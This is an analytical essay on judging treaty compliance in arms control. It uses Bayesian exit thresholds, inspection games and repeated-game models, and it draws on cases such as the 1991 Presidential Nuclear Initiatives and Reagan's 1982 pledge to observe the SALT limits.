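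The American evidence was also thinner than DiNanno's statement suggested. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that on 23 February his colleague Christopher Yeaw described a magnitude 2.75 seismic event, recorded at a station in Kazakhstan, as a "probable explosion". That station belongs to the same international network. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) quotes Floyd as saying that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and that their cause could not be established with confidence from this data alone. Washington and Floyd's organisation were interpreting at least some of the same recordings, so agreement between them would not have been independent confirmation. Kitov's *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026) lists three possibilities: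 an event too small for the network, an event that its data centre missed, or no event at all.

Washington may have secret evidence of another kind that justifies DiNanno's certainty. An on-site inspection might settle the matter, but the treaty has not entered into force, and it provides for inspections only after it does.

### The exit rule

Let *p* be the chance that the counterpart is violating the agreement. If the promisor stays and the counterpart is cheating, the promisor suffers the loss from holding back alone, *C*. If it leaves and the counterpart was complying, it suffers the loss from ending a sound agreement, *E*. Staying therefore has an expected loss of *p* × *C*, and leaving one of (1 − *p*) × *E*. The promisor should leave when

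*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *E*, or equivalently when *p* > *E* / (*C* + *E*).

If being cheated and ending the agreement needlessly would hurt the promisor equally, it should leave once a violation is more likely than not. If being cheated would hurt four times as much, it should leave once the probability of a violation reaches 20%. If ending the agreement needlessly would hurt four times as much, it should wait until the probability reaches 80%.

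Suppose two honest governments judge the same counterpart on the same evidence, both starting with a 5% estimate of the chance of a violation. One is within range of the counterpart's missiles and has few of its own, so its threshold for leaving is 20%. The other has a large reserve force and dreads an arms race, so its threshold is 80%. After one alarm, both raise their estimate to 30%, and only the exposed government leaves. A second alarm raises the estimate to 77%, and the secure government still stays. It would leave only after a third independent alarm raised the estimate to 96%.

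A violation finding therefore reflects the judge's stakes as well as the facts. When the exposed government announces a violation, an outsider who knows its threshold learns only that it puts the chance above 20%. Silence from the secure government does not clear the counterpart, since that government may say nothing even when it thinks a violation is 75% likely. This complicates good-faith review, because a court cannot infer dishonesty merely because another government reached the opposite finding on the same evidence. A promisor that has tired of an agreement also has little to lose by ending it, so its threshold falls even if it never says anything it disbelieves. Deliberately false findings are a further problem.

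The rule is a simplification, because a promisor can usually do something other than stay or leave. If staying under the limit for another month would do little harm, both governments would do better to seek a second source after the first alarm. The losses also depend on the size of the violation. Ten extra warheads do much less harm than a thousand, so a promisor should demand stronger evidence before leaving over ten.

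### Why "all others fully comply" rarely lasts

More counterparts mean more chances of a mistake. Suppose a promisor will keep its limits only while all ten of its counterparts fully comply, and all ten do. Its monitoring is now much better than before, with a 2% chance a year of a false finding about each counterpart. Over ten years that makes 100 separate chances of a false finding, and the probability of avoiding them all is 0.98^100, or about 13%. There is an even chance that the first false finding comes within three and a half years.

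The promisor can require two independent sources to agree before it finds a violation. The table compares this rule with acting on one source or on either of two, assuming each source has an 80% chance of detecting a violation and a 2% chance of a false alarm.

| What the promisor requires | Yearly chance of a false finding, per counterpart | Chance of none in ten years, with ten counterparts | Chance of detecting a real violation |
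|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm from its only source | 2% | 13% | 80% |
| Alarms from both of two independent sources | 0.04% | 96% | 64% |
| An alarm from either of two independent sources | About 4% | 2% | 96% |

Requiring both alarms eliminates almost all false findings, but the promisor then misses 36% of violations instead of 20%. It has a second chance to detect a violation that continues into the next year. If the two years' results are independent, it detects 87% of such violations by the end of the second year. It can also use the first alarm to direct a closer check, as in the proposal for satellites. If that check detects 95% of violations, the combined detection rate is 76%. The closer check is possible only if the counterpart admits inspectors or the promisor can carry it out without the counterpart's help.

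Even the stricter rule may be too loose if everyone makes the same conditional promise. Eleven parties that each judge the other ten once a year make 1,100 judgments in a decade. If their errors were independent, the chance of no false finding by any party would fall from 96% to about 64%. In practice, several parties would often misread the same event, so the chance should be higher than 64%, but a single mistaken departure may release all the others. Drafters of a treaty with many parties should avoid a condition that a single violation by any party can trigger.

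### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

Arms control officials have usually set their standards by how large a violation the monitoring must reveal and how early, and have seldom written them as probabilities. In the 1970s American officials required verification to be "adequate". According to a declassified paper released by the National Reconnaissance Office (2025), the American spy satellite agency, they judged the measures for the 1972 and 1974 agreements adequate largely on the experience of the late 1960s. The Reagan administration instead required "effective" verification, which the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes as a stricter test that emphasised on-site inspection.

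Paul Nitze, an American negotiator of the INF Treaty, gave the best-known definition of "effective" verification. The United States had to be able to detect any "militarily significant" breach of the limits in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. James Baker, as secretary of state, added that verification should detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. The New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* calls the combination the closest thing to an official American test.

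Applied to the exit rule, Nitze's test limits how much the promisor can lose by keeping its commitment while its counterpart cheats. If the promisor can count on discovering a dangerous violation before it matters, it can safely wait for better evidence. Baker's addition covers a counterpart that keeps its violations just below the level of military significance, year after year, hoping that no single one will seem worth a response.

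In *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, a 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Allan Krass traced the dispute over "adequate" and "effective" verification to military doctrine. People who thought small changes were unimportant when both arsenals were large accepted "adequate" verification, while those who saw value in even a marginal superiority demanded "effective" verification. Krass concluded that the only workable standard was the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. Nitze meant almost exactly this by "effective", so the two camps could share a definition and still disagree about which violations were significant. The two honest judges above disagreed in a similar way, about the losses and not the evidence.

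American officials have not made the standard more precise since. In March 2026, DiNanno told a Senate committee that agreements must be "verifiable and enforceable", but did not say how much certainty "verifiable" requires (*Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*).

### How the United States reports its findings

The fullest public example of a government judging other governments' compliance is the report that the U.S. Congress requires by 15 April each year, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Annual Report to Congress*. The latest public edition appears to be the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which mainly covers events in 2024.

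The State Department starts from the exact words of the obligation. It then considers intelligence, the results of agreed verification, public sources, diplomatic exchanges and any statements by the accused country. The Director of National Intelligence must concur in the report, and the department consults the defence and energy secretaries and the most senior US military officer. Some findings appear only in secret annexes.

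The department uses "violation" when it has determined that a state breached a legal obligation. If it has reason to suspect a breach but the facts or the law remain uncertain, it records a "compliance concern". This distinction is useful because it lets a government put a suspicion on record without claiming to have proved it. For political commitments, which would include a pledge like Lavrov's, the department speaks of "adherence" instead of compliance.

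Within these categories the department expresses its confidence in words. It says that the evidence on Burma "does not support a conclusion" of a violation of the NPT in 2024. It says it lacks the information to determine whether China has eliminated what Washington believes was a biological weapons programme. It finds Syria in violation for failing to declare a building at al-Kibar, which international inspectors judged "very likely" to have been a nuclear reactor. The department may be right to find a violation on the basis of a probability, but readers cannot see how high that probability had to be. On nuclear testing, in the 2025 edition the department says only that the United States "remains concerned" about Chinese and Russian adherence to their moratoria, but ten months later DiNanno presented the Chinese test as a fact.

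The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* also criticised the 2020 edition for offering little evidence. A government that has to protect its sources could answer part of this complaint by letting an independent reviewer compare its old findings with what later became known. Ford (2020), in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, reviewed 35 years of American assessments of Moscow, but he was then an assistant secretary in the department that prepares them.

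### When the counterpart adapts to the standard

The calculations so far have treated the chance of cheating as fixed, but a counterpart decides whether to cheat partly according to how the promisor checks. Dresher and Kuhn introduced inspection games, which are mathematical models of this contest, in the early 1960s with arms control in mind. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) describes the simplest version, in which one party chooses whether to inspect and the other whether to violate. If the inspector always inspected, the other side would comply and the inspections would be wasted, but if it never inspected, the other side would cheat. In the usual solution, both sides choose at random, the inspector with a certain probability of inspecting and the other side with a certain probability of violating.

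To illustrate, suppose that the counterpart gains 1 from undetected cheating and loses 4 if caught. It has no reason to cheat if its chance of being caught is at least one in five, so an inspector that detects 80% of violations has to inspect a quarter of the time. Now suppose that an inspection costs the inspector 1 and that catching a violation is worth 25. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the counterpart cheats at least 5% of the time, since 5% × 80% × 25 equals 1. In equilibrium the counterpart therefore cheats 5% of the time. A heavier penalty for cheating would let the inspector inspect less often but would leave that 5% unchanged. Cheaper inspections would lower it, while damaging false alarms would raise it by making each inspection less worthwhile. Governments don't actually decide at random whether to violate treaties, so the exact figures mean little, but the starting probability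 in Bayes' rule clearly depends on the inspections.

The timing of checks also matters. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalises Dresher's game, in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods and the counterpart can count the inspections. If the inspector has one inspection for two years, and the counterpart gains as much from an undetected violation as it loses from a detected one, the inspector should inspect in the first year with a probability of only one third, because after a first-year inspection the counterpart can cheat safely in the second. A promisor with a limited number of checks should keep some in reserve and not reveal when it will use them.

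A known limit on false alarms can help a cheat. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) considers how inspectors might monitor naval reactors by detecting antineutrinos, particles that reactors emit. The inspectors must keep false alarms below 5%. The inspected country can arrange its reactors to force the inspectors to set the alarm level as high as possible, which reduces their chance of detecting a diversion of nuclear material. The proposed solution is to design the monitoring for the worst arrangement the country could choose. A promisor that publishes its standard of proof should likewise consider how well its monitoring would work against a counterpart that has read the standard.

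### What the promisor can fix in advance

The promisor should first list and define the indicators it will count, because disputes over terms are much harder to settle after an accusation. START I had 124 definitions, as Ifft notes in the Deep Cuts Commission's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*. For a limit on deployed warheads, the indicators might include launchers outside declared bases, unexplained work on missile front sections and refused inspections. Analysts should estimate beforehand how often each indicator would appear if the counterpart were complying. Without that estimate, they cannot calculate how strongly an alarm indicates a violation.

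A government should also set its thresholds before it sees the evidence, while nobody knows whom they will favour. It can set a low threshold for asking questions and a higher one for suspending its promise. A figure such as 75% is falsely precise, because the starting probability is partly guesswork, but "we assess" and "probable" conceal the same guesswork. With a number, others can see which assumption they reject and, after enough cases, check whether events given a 75% chance happened about three times in four.

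Specifying the sources of evidence is harder. In the SIPRI book, Krass saw advantages in leaving "national technical means" undefined in treaties, because this avoided long haggling over arbitrary limits and left each side free to adopt new technology and combine different kinds of evidence. A promisor can keep that freedom by requiring two independent kinds of source without naming any satellite or agent.

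Dissent needs a separate rule, because governments tend to present their findings as unanimous. If one agency estimates 80% and another 40%, an average of 60% hides what is probably a disagreement about a particular piece of evidence. The promisor should record both figures and the reason for the difference. The officials who estimate the probability should not be the ones who decide whether to leave.

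The model clause could include these rules in a new paragraph after the one on notice:

> 4a. Our country will send a notice only if its analysts put the probability of the event at 75% or more, based on evidence from at least two sources that do not depend on the same sensor, informant or analysis. The notice will state the probability and the estimate of any agency that disagrees. Our country will review the probability after the other party answers, and will not suspend its promise if the probability has fallen below 75%.

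A threshold of 75% implies that the promisor considers ending the agreement needlessly three times as bad as staying in it while the other party cheats. With the illustrative monitoring and a 5% initial probability of cheating, two independent alarms raise the probability just above the threshold. A government determined to leave could still press its analysts to raise a 60% estimate to 76%, but their dissent would be on record and later evidence might discredit the estimate.

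## Testing whether the promise and the threat pay

The promisor can use the exit rule to determine when it would be better off leaving than staying. The counterpart will comply only if it expects to be better off complying than cheating. That depends on what it expects the promisor to do after an alarm and after no alarm.

### When complying pays

The repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of cooperation between rivals, can represent this choice. In each period, say a year, the counterpart complies or cheats. It receives *R* if both sides comply, *T* if it cheats while the promisor complies, and *P* in every period after the agreement ends. *T* is larger than *R*, so cheating is tempting, and *R* is larger than *P*, so the counterpart prefers the agreement to none. The discount factor *d* is the value today of a payoff of 1 next period. The promisor's monitoring raises an alarm with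 probability *q* if the counterpart cheats and *f* if it complies. In this version, the promisor leaves the agreement permanently after any alarm.

Let *V* be the total value to the counterpart of always complying. It receives *R* now. With probability 1 − *f* there is no alarm, and next period it is in the same position again. With probability *f* a false alarm ends the agreement, and it receives *P* for ever, which is worth *P*/(1 − *d*). Therefore

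*V* = *R* + *d*[(1 − *f*)*V* + *f* × *P*/(1 − *d*)].

Rearranging gives the surplus, the amount by which the agreement beats having none:

*V* − *P*/(1 − *d*) = (*R* − *P*) / (1 − *d*(1 − *f*)).

If the counterpart cheats once, it gains *T* − *R* immediately but raises its chance of losing the agreement from *f* to *q*. Its expected loss is *d*(*q* − *f*) times the surplus. Complying pays if this loss is at least as large as the gain, which means that

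*d*(*q* − *f*)(*R* − *P*) ≥ (*T* − *R*)(1 − *d*(1 − *f*)).

If cheating once does not pay, neither does cheating repeatedly.

Take *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1, *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1. With a detection rate of 80%, the left side is 1.26 and the right side is 0.38, so the counterpart complies. With a detection rate of 30%, the left side falls to 0.36, so the counterpart cheats. The break-even rate is about 31%, which is low because the counterpart has many future years of cooperation to lose.

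If the temptation *T* rose to 10, the right side would be 1.33, and even 80% detection would not be enough. The size of the temptation depends partly on the limit the parties choose. Coe and Vaynman point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that a technically capable state needs closer monitoring under a limit of zero nuclear weapons than under a limit of a hundred, because cheating from zero would shift the balance of power more.

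### A judge that the counterpart does not trust

Now suppose the counterpart believes that in half of all periods the promisor will declare a violation and leave regardless of what its monitoring shows, and in the other half will act on its alarms as before. If the counterpart cheats, the promisor leaves with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.9. If it complies, the promisor leaves with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55. The left side of the condition falls to 0.63 and the right side rises to 1.19, so the counterpart cheats.

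It does so even though the promisor is now more likely to leave after a violation, because complying no longer does much to keep the promisor in the agreement. Cheating used to raise the chance of losing the agreement by 70 percentage points and now raises it by only 35. The counterpart also has less to lose, because if it complies it can expect the agreement to last less than two periods instead of ten. The expected loss from cheating once falls from 6.6 to 1.1, which is less than the unchanged gain of 2.

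Better satellites would not solve this problem. If monitoring caught every violation and never raised a false alarm, but the promisor still left half the time regardless, the two sides of the condition would be 0.90 and 1.10. Even when detection is good, the counterpart has less reason to comply if it doesn't trust the judge. An honest promisor has the same problem if its counterpart wrongly believes the promisor is looking for an excuse to leave.

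A 50% chance of an arbitrary exit every year is extreme. With the original monitoring, the counterpart would keep complying unless it put that chance above about 31%. But when the temptation to cheat is strong, with *T* at 9, the counterpart complies if it trusts the promisor completely and cheats if it sees even a 5% yearly chance of such an exit.

Even an honest promisor can earn this distrust. In the SIPRI book on verification, Krass wrote that assessing evidence of non-compliance cannot be separated from the political and psychological atmosphere. A counterpart may therefore expect more false findings whenever relations deteriorate, regardless of its own conduct.

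### Will the promisor carry out its threat?

A promisor may also see a violation and do nothing. Fred Iklé, who later headed the American arms control agency, studied this problem for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He developed the argument in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) quotes at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*. Iklé expected a violator to ask whether it could discourage, circumvent or absorb the reaction. He thought world opinion would not frighten it much, because people soon forget, and that the injured government might not want to risk its other policies over a violation that had already happened.

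Iklé distinguished two military responses to a violation. Restorative measures bring back the situation that would have existed without the agreement. They deter weakly because a violator ends up no worse off if caught and ahead if not, which Iklé described as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had never signed, but they require a "double sacrifice" from the injured state, which must spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

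The model so far has used a restorative response, in which the counterpart falls back to *P*. If the promisor instead pushed the counterpart's payoff down to 0 in every later period, 30% detection would be enough, because the left side of the condition would be 0.54 and the right side would still be 0.38. But innocent counterparts would suffer the heavier punishment too. With a 10% false-alarm rate, the value of complying would fall from 20.5 to 15.8, compared with 10 for having no agreement. A punishment that hurts the promisor so much is also harder to believe.

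One reply to Iklé is that an uncertain threat can still deter. With the original payoffs and 80% detection, the counterpart complies even if the promisor acts on only one alarm in five. Under these assumptions, a hesitant judge does less harm than an arbitrary one, and the agreement survives more false alarms. But a counterpart that has seen several alarms go unanswered may conclude that the promisor will never act. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, claims that Washington typically avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process.

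Roberts's second reply is that the tools have improved. Since 1961 governments have set up joint commissions and inspectorates, and the Security Council has taken on a role in judging non-compliance. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, said sanctions were instrumental in moving its leaders. That success did not last, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT.

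Edward Green and Robert Porter described a deeper difficulty in their 1984 paper about cartels. The firms in their model agree to restrict output but can see only the market price, not what the others produce. The price falls when a firm cheats, but also when demand is weak. To deter cheating, the firms start a price war whenever the price drops below a set level. No firm cheats, but weak demand still sets off price wars, and if the firms stopped fighting them, cheating would begin.

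The same holds for a promisor and its counterpart. If the condition for compliance is met, a rational counterpart complies, so every alarm is false. A promisor that reasons this way will want to ignore the alarm, but a counterpart that expects this can cheat. The best answer to this problem is that governments know less about each other than the model assumes. A promisor cannot observe *T* or *d*, so it can never be certain that its counterpart would not gain from cheating, and an alarm is still evidence of cheating. Governments can also ask for an explanation or look more closely, which Green and Porter's firms cannot.

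Their firms end each price war after a fixed time. A promisor can do the same by suspending its promise for a few periods and then returning to the limits. The table uses the original payoffs, with an 80% chance of detecting cheating and a 10% chance of a false alarm. The counterpart gains 2 by cheating once.

| Length of suspension after an alarm | Expected loss from cheating once | Does the counterpart comply? | Surplus over having no agreement |
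|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 1.2 | No | Not achieved |
| 2 periods | 2.04 | Yes, barely | 17.1 |
| 3 periods | 2.7 | Yes | 16.1 |
| 5 periods | 3.8 | Yes | 14.6 |
| Permanent | 6.6 | Yes | 10.5 |

Permanent exit deters cheating by a wide margin but loses almost half of the 20 that the agreement would be worth without false alarms. A three-period suspension still deters cheating by some margin and keeps about 80% of that value. The promisor also has less reason to hesitate over a suspension that it knows will end. The parties can return to the agreement only if its limits still make sense by then, which they may not if both sides have used the suspension to build.

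### Why an honest state may refuse inspection

Raising the detection rate usually requires the counterpart's help, and Coe and Vaynman explain why even an honest counterpart may refuse. In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. If the first state opens itself to inspectors, the second is more likely to detect arming, but it may also learn where the first is weak. An agreement therefore requires monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or start an arms race. If deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe, no agreement is possible.

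Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections of presidential palaces and the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam Hussein also lived in them. The security office was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and protecting his life. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Senior American officials took his obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the war in 2003.

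A promisor can make the same mistake when it judges a counterpart. Suppose a guilty state would refuse an inspection 90% of the time, and an innocent state with other secrets would refuse it 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a refusal then multiplies the odds of a violation by only 1.5. The model clause treats a long refusal as grounds for leaving, so it is fair only if its annex leaves out checks that an innocent party could not safely allow.

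Intrusive monitoring can also make the counterpart trust the judge less. If inspections give the promisor targeting information, the promisor gains more from leaving, and the counterpart has more reason to expect it to leave on a pretext. The detection rate and the expected rate of arbitrary exits would then both rise, and the counterpart could end up less willing to comply.

The trade-off varies in severity. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspection of its land and air forces, partly because France might discover how small British stocks were and stop trusting Britain's guarantee against Germany. But the great powers did limit battleships, which took years to build in open yards and which spies could count without permission.

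Negotiators can also design inspections to be less intrusive. Early in the INF talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. Its later proposal gave inspectors access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. Soviet leaders meanwhile concluded that their military resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

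The best reason to be cautious about the theory is that Coe and Vaynman measure the trade-off largely by what officials said about it, and an official who dislikes an agreement for other reasons can cite secrecy instead. They suggest a neutral monitor that would report only whether a state had complied, but they acknowledge that both sides would have to trust it and that the United States set a discouraging precedent when it infiltrated the inspectors in Iraq.

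### Would a neutral judge help?

Guzman objected that tribunals damage the loser's reputation without benefiting anyone. This objection is strongest when the stakes are high, because the loss of reputation is then too small to affect whether a state cheats. In such cases, a tribunal adds to the damage to violators' reputations but prevents few violations.

Mistakes weaken the case for a tribunal further. Guzman assumes that outsiders know how often a tribunal errs and discount its rulings accordingly. If it blames the wrong state in one case out of four, then on his assumptions a guilty state can expect to lose 62.5% of the reputation it would lose before a perfect tribunal, and the innocent state 37.5% of that amount. Outsiders would presumably discount a rival government's finding even more heavily, so a state that judges compliance itself would harm a guilty counterpart less, and an innocent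 one more, than it might think.

In Guzman's model, a tribunal works by adding a penalty for the violator. The repeated game suggests that it could also help by tying the promisor's exit more closely to the counterpart's conduct. A panel that could not punish anyone, and only ruled on whether the promisor's evidence supported its finding, could reduce arbitrary exits and so leave both sides better off. Guzman notes that leaders can find it easier to change policy after a ruling than after a negotiation, because they can blame the tribunal. His point about high stakes still applies, since a government that believed its survival was at risk would leave without waiting for the panel.

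### Devices that could make the condition believable

In a 1997 article on signalling, James Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to make its intentions believable. It can tie its hands by creating a penalty it will suffer only if it breaks its word, such as voters' anger over a broken public pledge. Or it can sink costs by taking on an expense in advance that only a serious government would accept, such as the expense of moving troops. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely once they have committed.

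Self-judgment weakens a public pledge to stay while others comply, because the pledge binds a government only if its audience can tell whether they are complying. In a country where the government controls the press, even an absurd finding about compliance may do it little political harm at home. Sunk costs do not depend on the finding, but they often support the threat to leave instead of the promise to stay. Keeping spare missiles ready for rapid deployment, for example, makes the threat more believable and the promise less so.

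Each row of the next table applies one device to the case of the untrusted judge. The effect sizes are assumptions, chosen to show what a device would have to achieve.

| Device | Assumed effect | Chance of exit if the counterpart cheats / complies | Two sides of the condition | Does the counterpart comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Arbitrary exit half the time | 90% / 55% | 0.63 against 1.19 | No |
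| Published evidence | Arbitrary exits fall to 20%, but detection falls to 60% because sources are exposed | 68% / 28% | 0.72 against 0.70 | Barely |
| Consent of a legislature or ally | Arbitrary exits fall to 10%, but a quarter of responses to alarms are blocked | 64% / 17% | 0.85 against 0.50 | Yes |
| Delay and a right to answer | The counterpart clears up half of false alarms and talks its way out of a tenth of true ones | 86% / 53% | 0.60 against 1.15 | No |
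| Promisor's deposit, lost if a neutral panel rejects its finding | Arbitrary exits fall to 20% | 84% / 28% | 1.01 against 0.70 | Yes |

Published evidence has a poor record. Iklé wanted evidence that would strike the public "as authoritative and impartial". Roberts recounts that in the "Yellow Rain" affair the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. By his account, many friendly governments were unconvinced and concluded that Washington had muddled its evidence. He adds that governments find it more convenient to dispute evidence than to act on it. Publication may also help the next violator hide. These are reasons to show the evidence to a few trusted outsiders, even if it cannot all be published.

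Requiring consent does well in the table because it prevents many bad exits and only a few good ones. This works only if the body that consents is independent of the government and has something to lose. American presidents have shown that a government can easily bypass its legislature. George W. Bush, for example, took the United States out of the ABM Treaty without a vote in Congress. Allies are more independent but may have too little at stake. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states little in Iraq's, because the weapons did not threaten them. A promisor should seek the consent of allies within range of the same weapons, because they would suffer from both a missed violation and a needless arms race.

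Delay corrects honest mistakes but does not change the mind of a promisor that has already decided to leave. It helps when the judge is trusted, because it halves false alarms and reduces detection only slightly, but it barely changes the result when the judge is untrusted. Shorter suspensions fail in the same way. If the promisor leaves half the time regardless, no suspension makes the counterpart comply, whether it lasts one period or forever.

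Putting assets at risk is the oldest of these devices. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, recalls that ancient despots who hated each other exchanged hostages to enforce their bargains. Money would be the modern equivalent. Guzman thinks that payments to the injured party would make states more willing to accept tribunals, but he notes that states seldom pay each other.

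If the counterpart posted a deposit that the promisor could seize on its own finding, an untrusted promisor would seize it whether or not the counterpart had complied. The deposit would have to be worth about 18 in the units of the example to deter cheating. Without a deposit, the agreement is worth only 3.4 more to the counterpart than no agreement, so the counterpart would refuse to sign. A deposit posted by the promisor avoids this problem but needs a neutral panel, and a promisor that insists on judging for itself may not accept one even for this limited purpose.

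### When both sides want the cuts

All these devices are meant for a counterpart that is tempted to cheat. Without that temptation, two governments can achieve a lot through promises alone. Schelling suggested that a state could begin to hold back and continue only as long as the other side did the same. In *Strategy and Arms Control*, the book he wrote with Morton Halperin in 1961, he called this "inducing and reciprocating arms restraint", according to Arms Control Wonk (2019), a specialist website.

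Schelling's example was the moratorium on nuclear tests then in force between the United States and the Soviet Union. There was no formal agreement, and neither side had a right to inspect. He thought both were probably keeping the moratorium, except perhaps for tests that were easy to disguise, because each expected the other to resume testing if it did so itself. He explained that the moratorium was simple because rivals who do not negotiate can converge on a ban on all tests, but hardly on a selective ban with different yields and altitudes for each side.

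The moratorium ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. The United States carried out its implicit threat by resuming its own tests two weeks later, so the collapse does not show that the threat was empty. Moscow knew the Americans would probably test again and evidently thought its own tests were worth it. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of arms races in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, lists further hazards for unspoken bargains, including poor intelligence, misinterpretation and governments that do not fully control their own forces.

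Thirty years later, a larger experiment went better. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons worldwide. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for the battlefield or for use at sea) from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited Moscow to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and in January 1992 Bush and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, each added more. These pledges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, were not a treaty and included no inspections or exchange of data.

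Within about ten months, the United States had withdrawn its ground-launched weapons from Europe and Asia and removed the tactical weapons from its ships. By May 1992, Russia had moved the Soviet tactical weapons in the other former republics to its own territory. The two countries took thousands of warheads out of service in much less time than it would have taken to negotiate rules for counting them.

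Both governments had their own reasons to want this. A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 had raised fears that the Soviet state would lose control of small, portable nuclear weapons scattered across its republics. With the Cold War ending, American commanders had little use for nuclear artillery shells. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises a 2026 book which argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make arms control possible, and the Soviet collapse is a strong example.

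In the model, a state that wants the cuts for its own sake has a *T* below *R*, so it has nothing to gain from cheating. The right side of the condition is then negative, and the state complies even if the other side's monitoring is no better than guessing. It would also comply if the judge were untrusted.

The initiatives were weaker where governments had less desire to cut. Yeltsin promised to eliminate only a third of Russia's sea-based tactical warheads and half of those for aircraft and air defence. Nobody outside Russia could establish how far it kept these promises, because estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 ranged from roughly 15,000 warheads to more than 20,000. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, expressed concern that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the initiatives had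 been gestures of goodwill, not obligations. The United States did not respond by redeploying nuclear artillery or returning tactical weapons to its surface ships, probably because it still did not want them there.

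## The American pledge to keep the SALT limits, 1980 to 1986

In 1991 both governments wanted most of the cuts they promised, but in 1982 the United States made a promise about limits that its president openly disliked. It promised to stay within two nuclear agreements, one expired and the other unratified, as long as the Soviet Union showed "equal restraint", and Washington alone would judge whether it did. On 1 August 2025 the State Department's Office of the Historian published a volume of government papers from those years, so readers can now compare what the US government announced with what its officials told one another. *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter* (Wilson, 2025) discusses the volume.

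### Two agreements and one condition

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, produced a five-year agreement in 1972 that capped American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles. When it expired in 1977, the two countries' foreign ministers each said that their country would keep observing it. According to *Memorandum From Robert Linhard and Sven Kraemer*, written by two White House staff members, the ministers used different words so that nobody could treat their statements as a binding agreement.

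President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II in June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on the treaty, and it never voted. In 1980 he announced that the United States would comply with the treaty as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against SALT II, told Moscow in 1981 that he did not intend to ratify it. In Linhard and Kraemer's view, this ended even the small duty that a signature creates. Yet in May 1982, just before new talks on strategic arms, Reagan decided not to "undercut" either SALT agreement as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. His officials called this policy interim restraint.

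"Equal restraint" could mean keeping the numerical limits, obeying every provision or holding back in general. Reagan also required that the policy not harm American security as Soviet forces grew, so he could end it even if the Soviet Union kept every rule.

Most of the limits applied to MIRVs, missiles with several warheads that can each hit a different target. The main figures come from Reagan's *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1986) and a briefing, *Memorandum From William Wright, Robert Linhard, and Sven Kraemer*.

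| What counted | Limit | Position in the spring of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based MIRVed missiles | 820 | Soviet Union within a few launchers of it |
| Launchers for all MIRVed missiles, on land and in submarines | 1,200 | Soviet Union within a few launchers of it; the next American submarine would exceed it |
| The same launchers plus bombers carrying cruise missiles | 1,320 | The 131st American bomber would exceed it |
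| All long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,250 | Soviet Union above 2,500 |
| American submarine missile launchers, under the 1972 agreement | 656 | The next American submarine would exceed it |

The Soviet Union could build more MIRVed missiles only if it dismantled old ones. The United States faced the same choice whenever it finished a new Trident submarine or fitted another bomber with cruise missiles.

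### What Washington accused Moscow of

The two governments discussed accusations in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body they had set up in 1972. In the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* of 16 April 1986, Secretary of State George Shultz named the three violations that mattered most to him: a second new land-based missile, encrypted test data and a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia.

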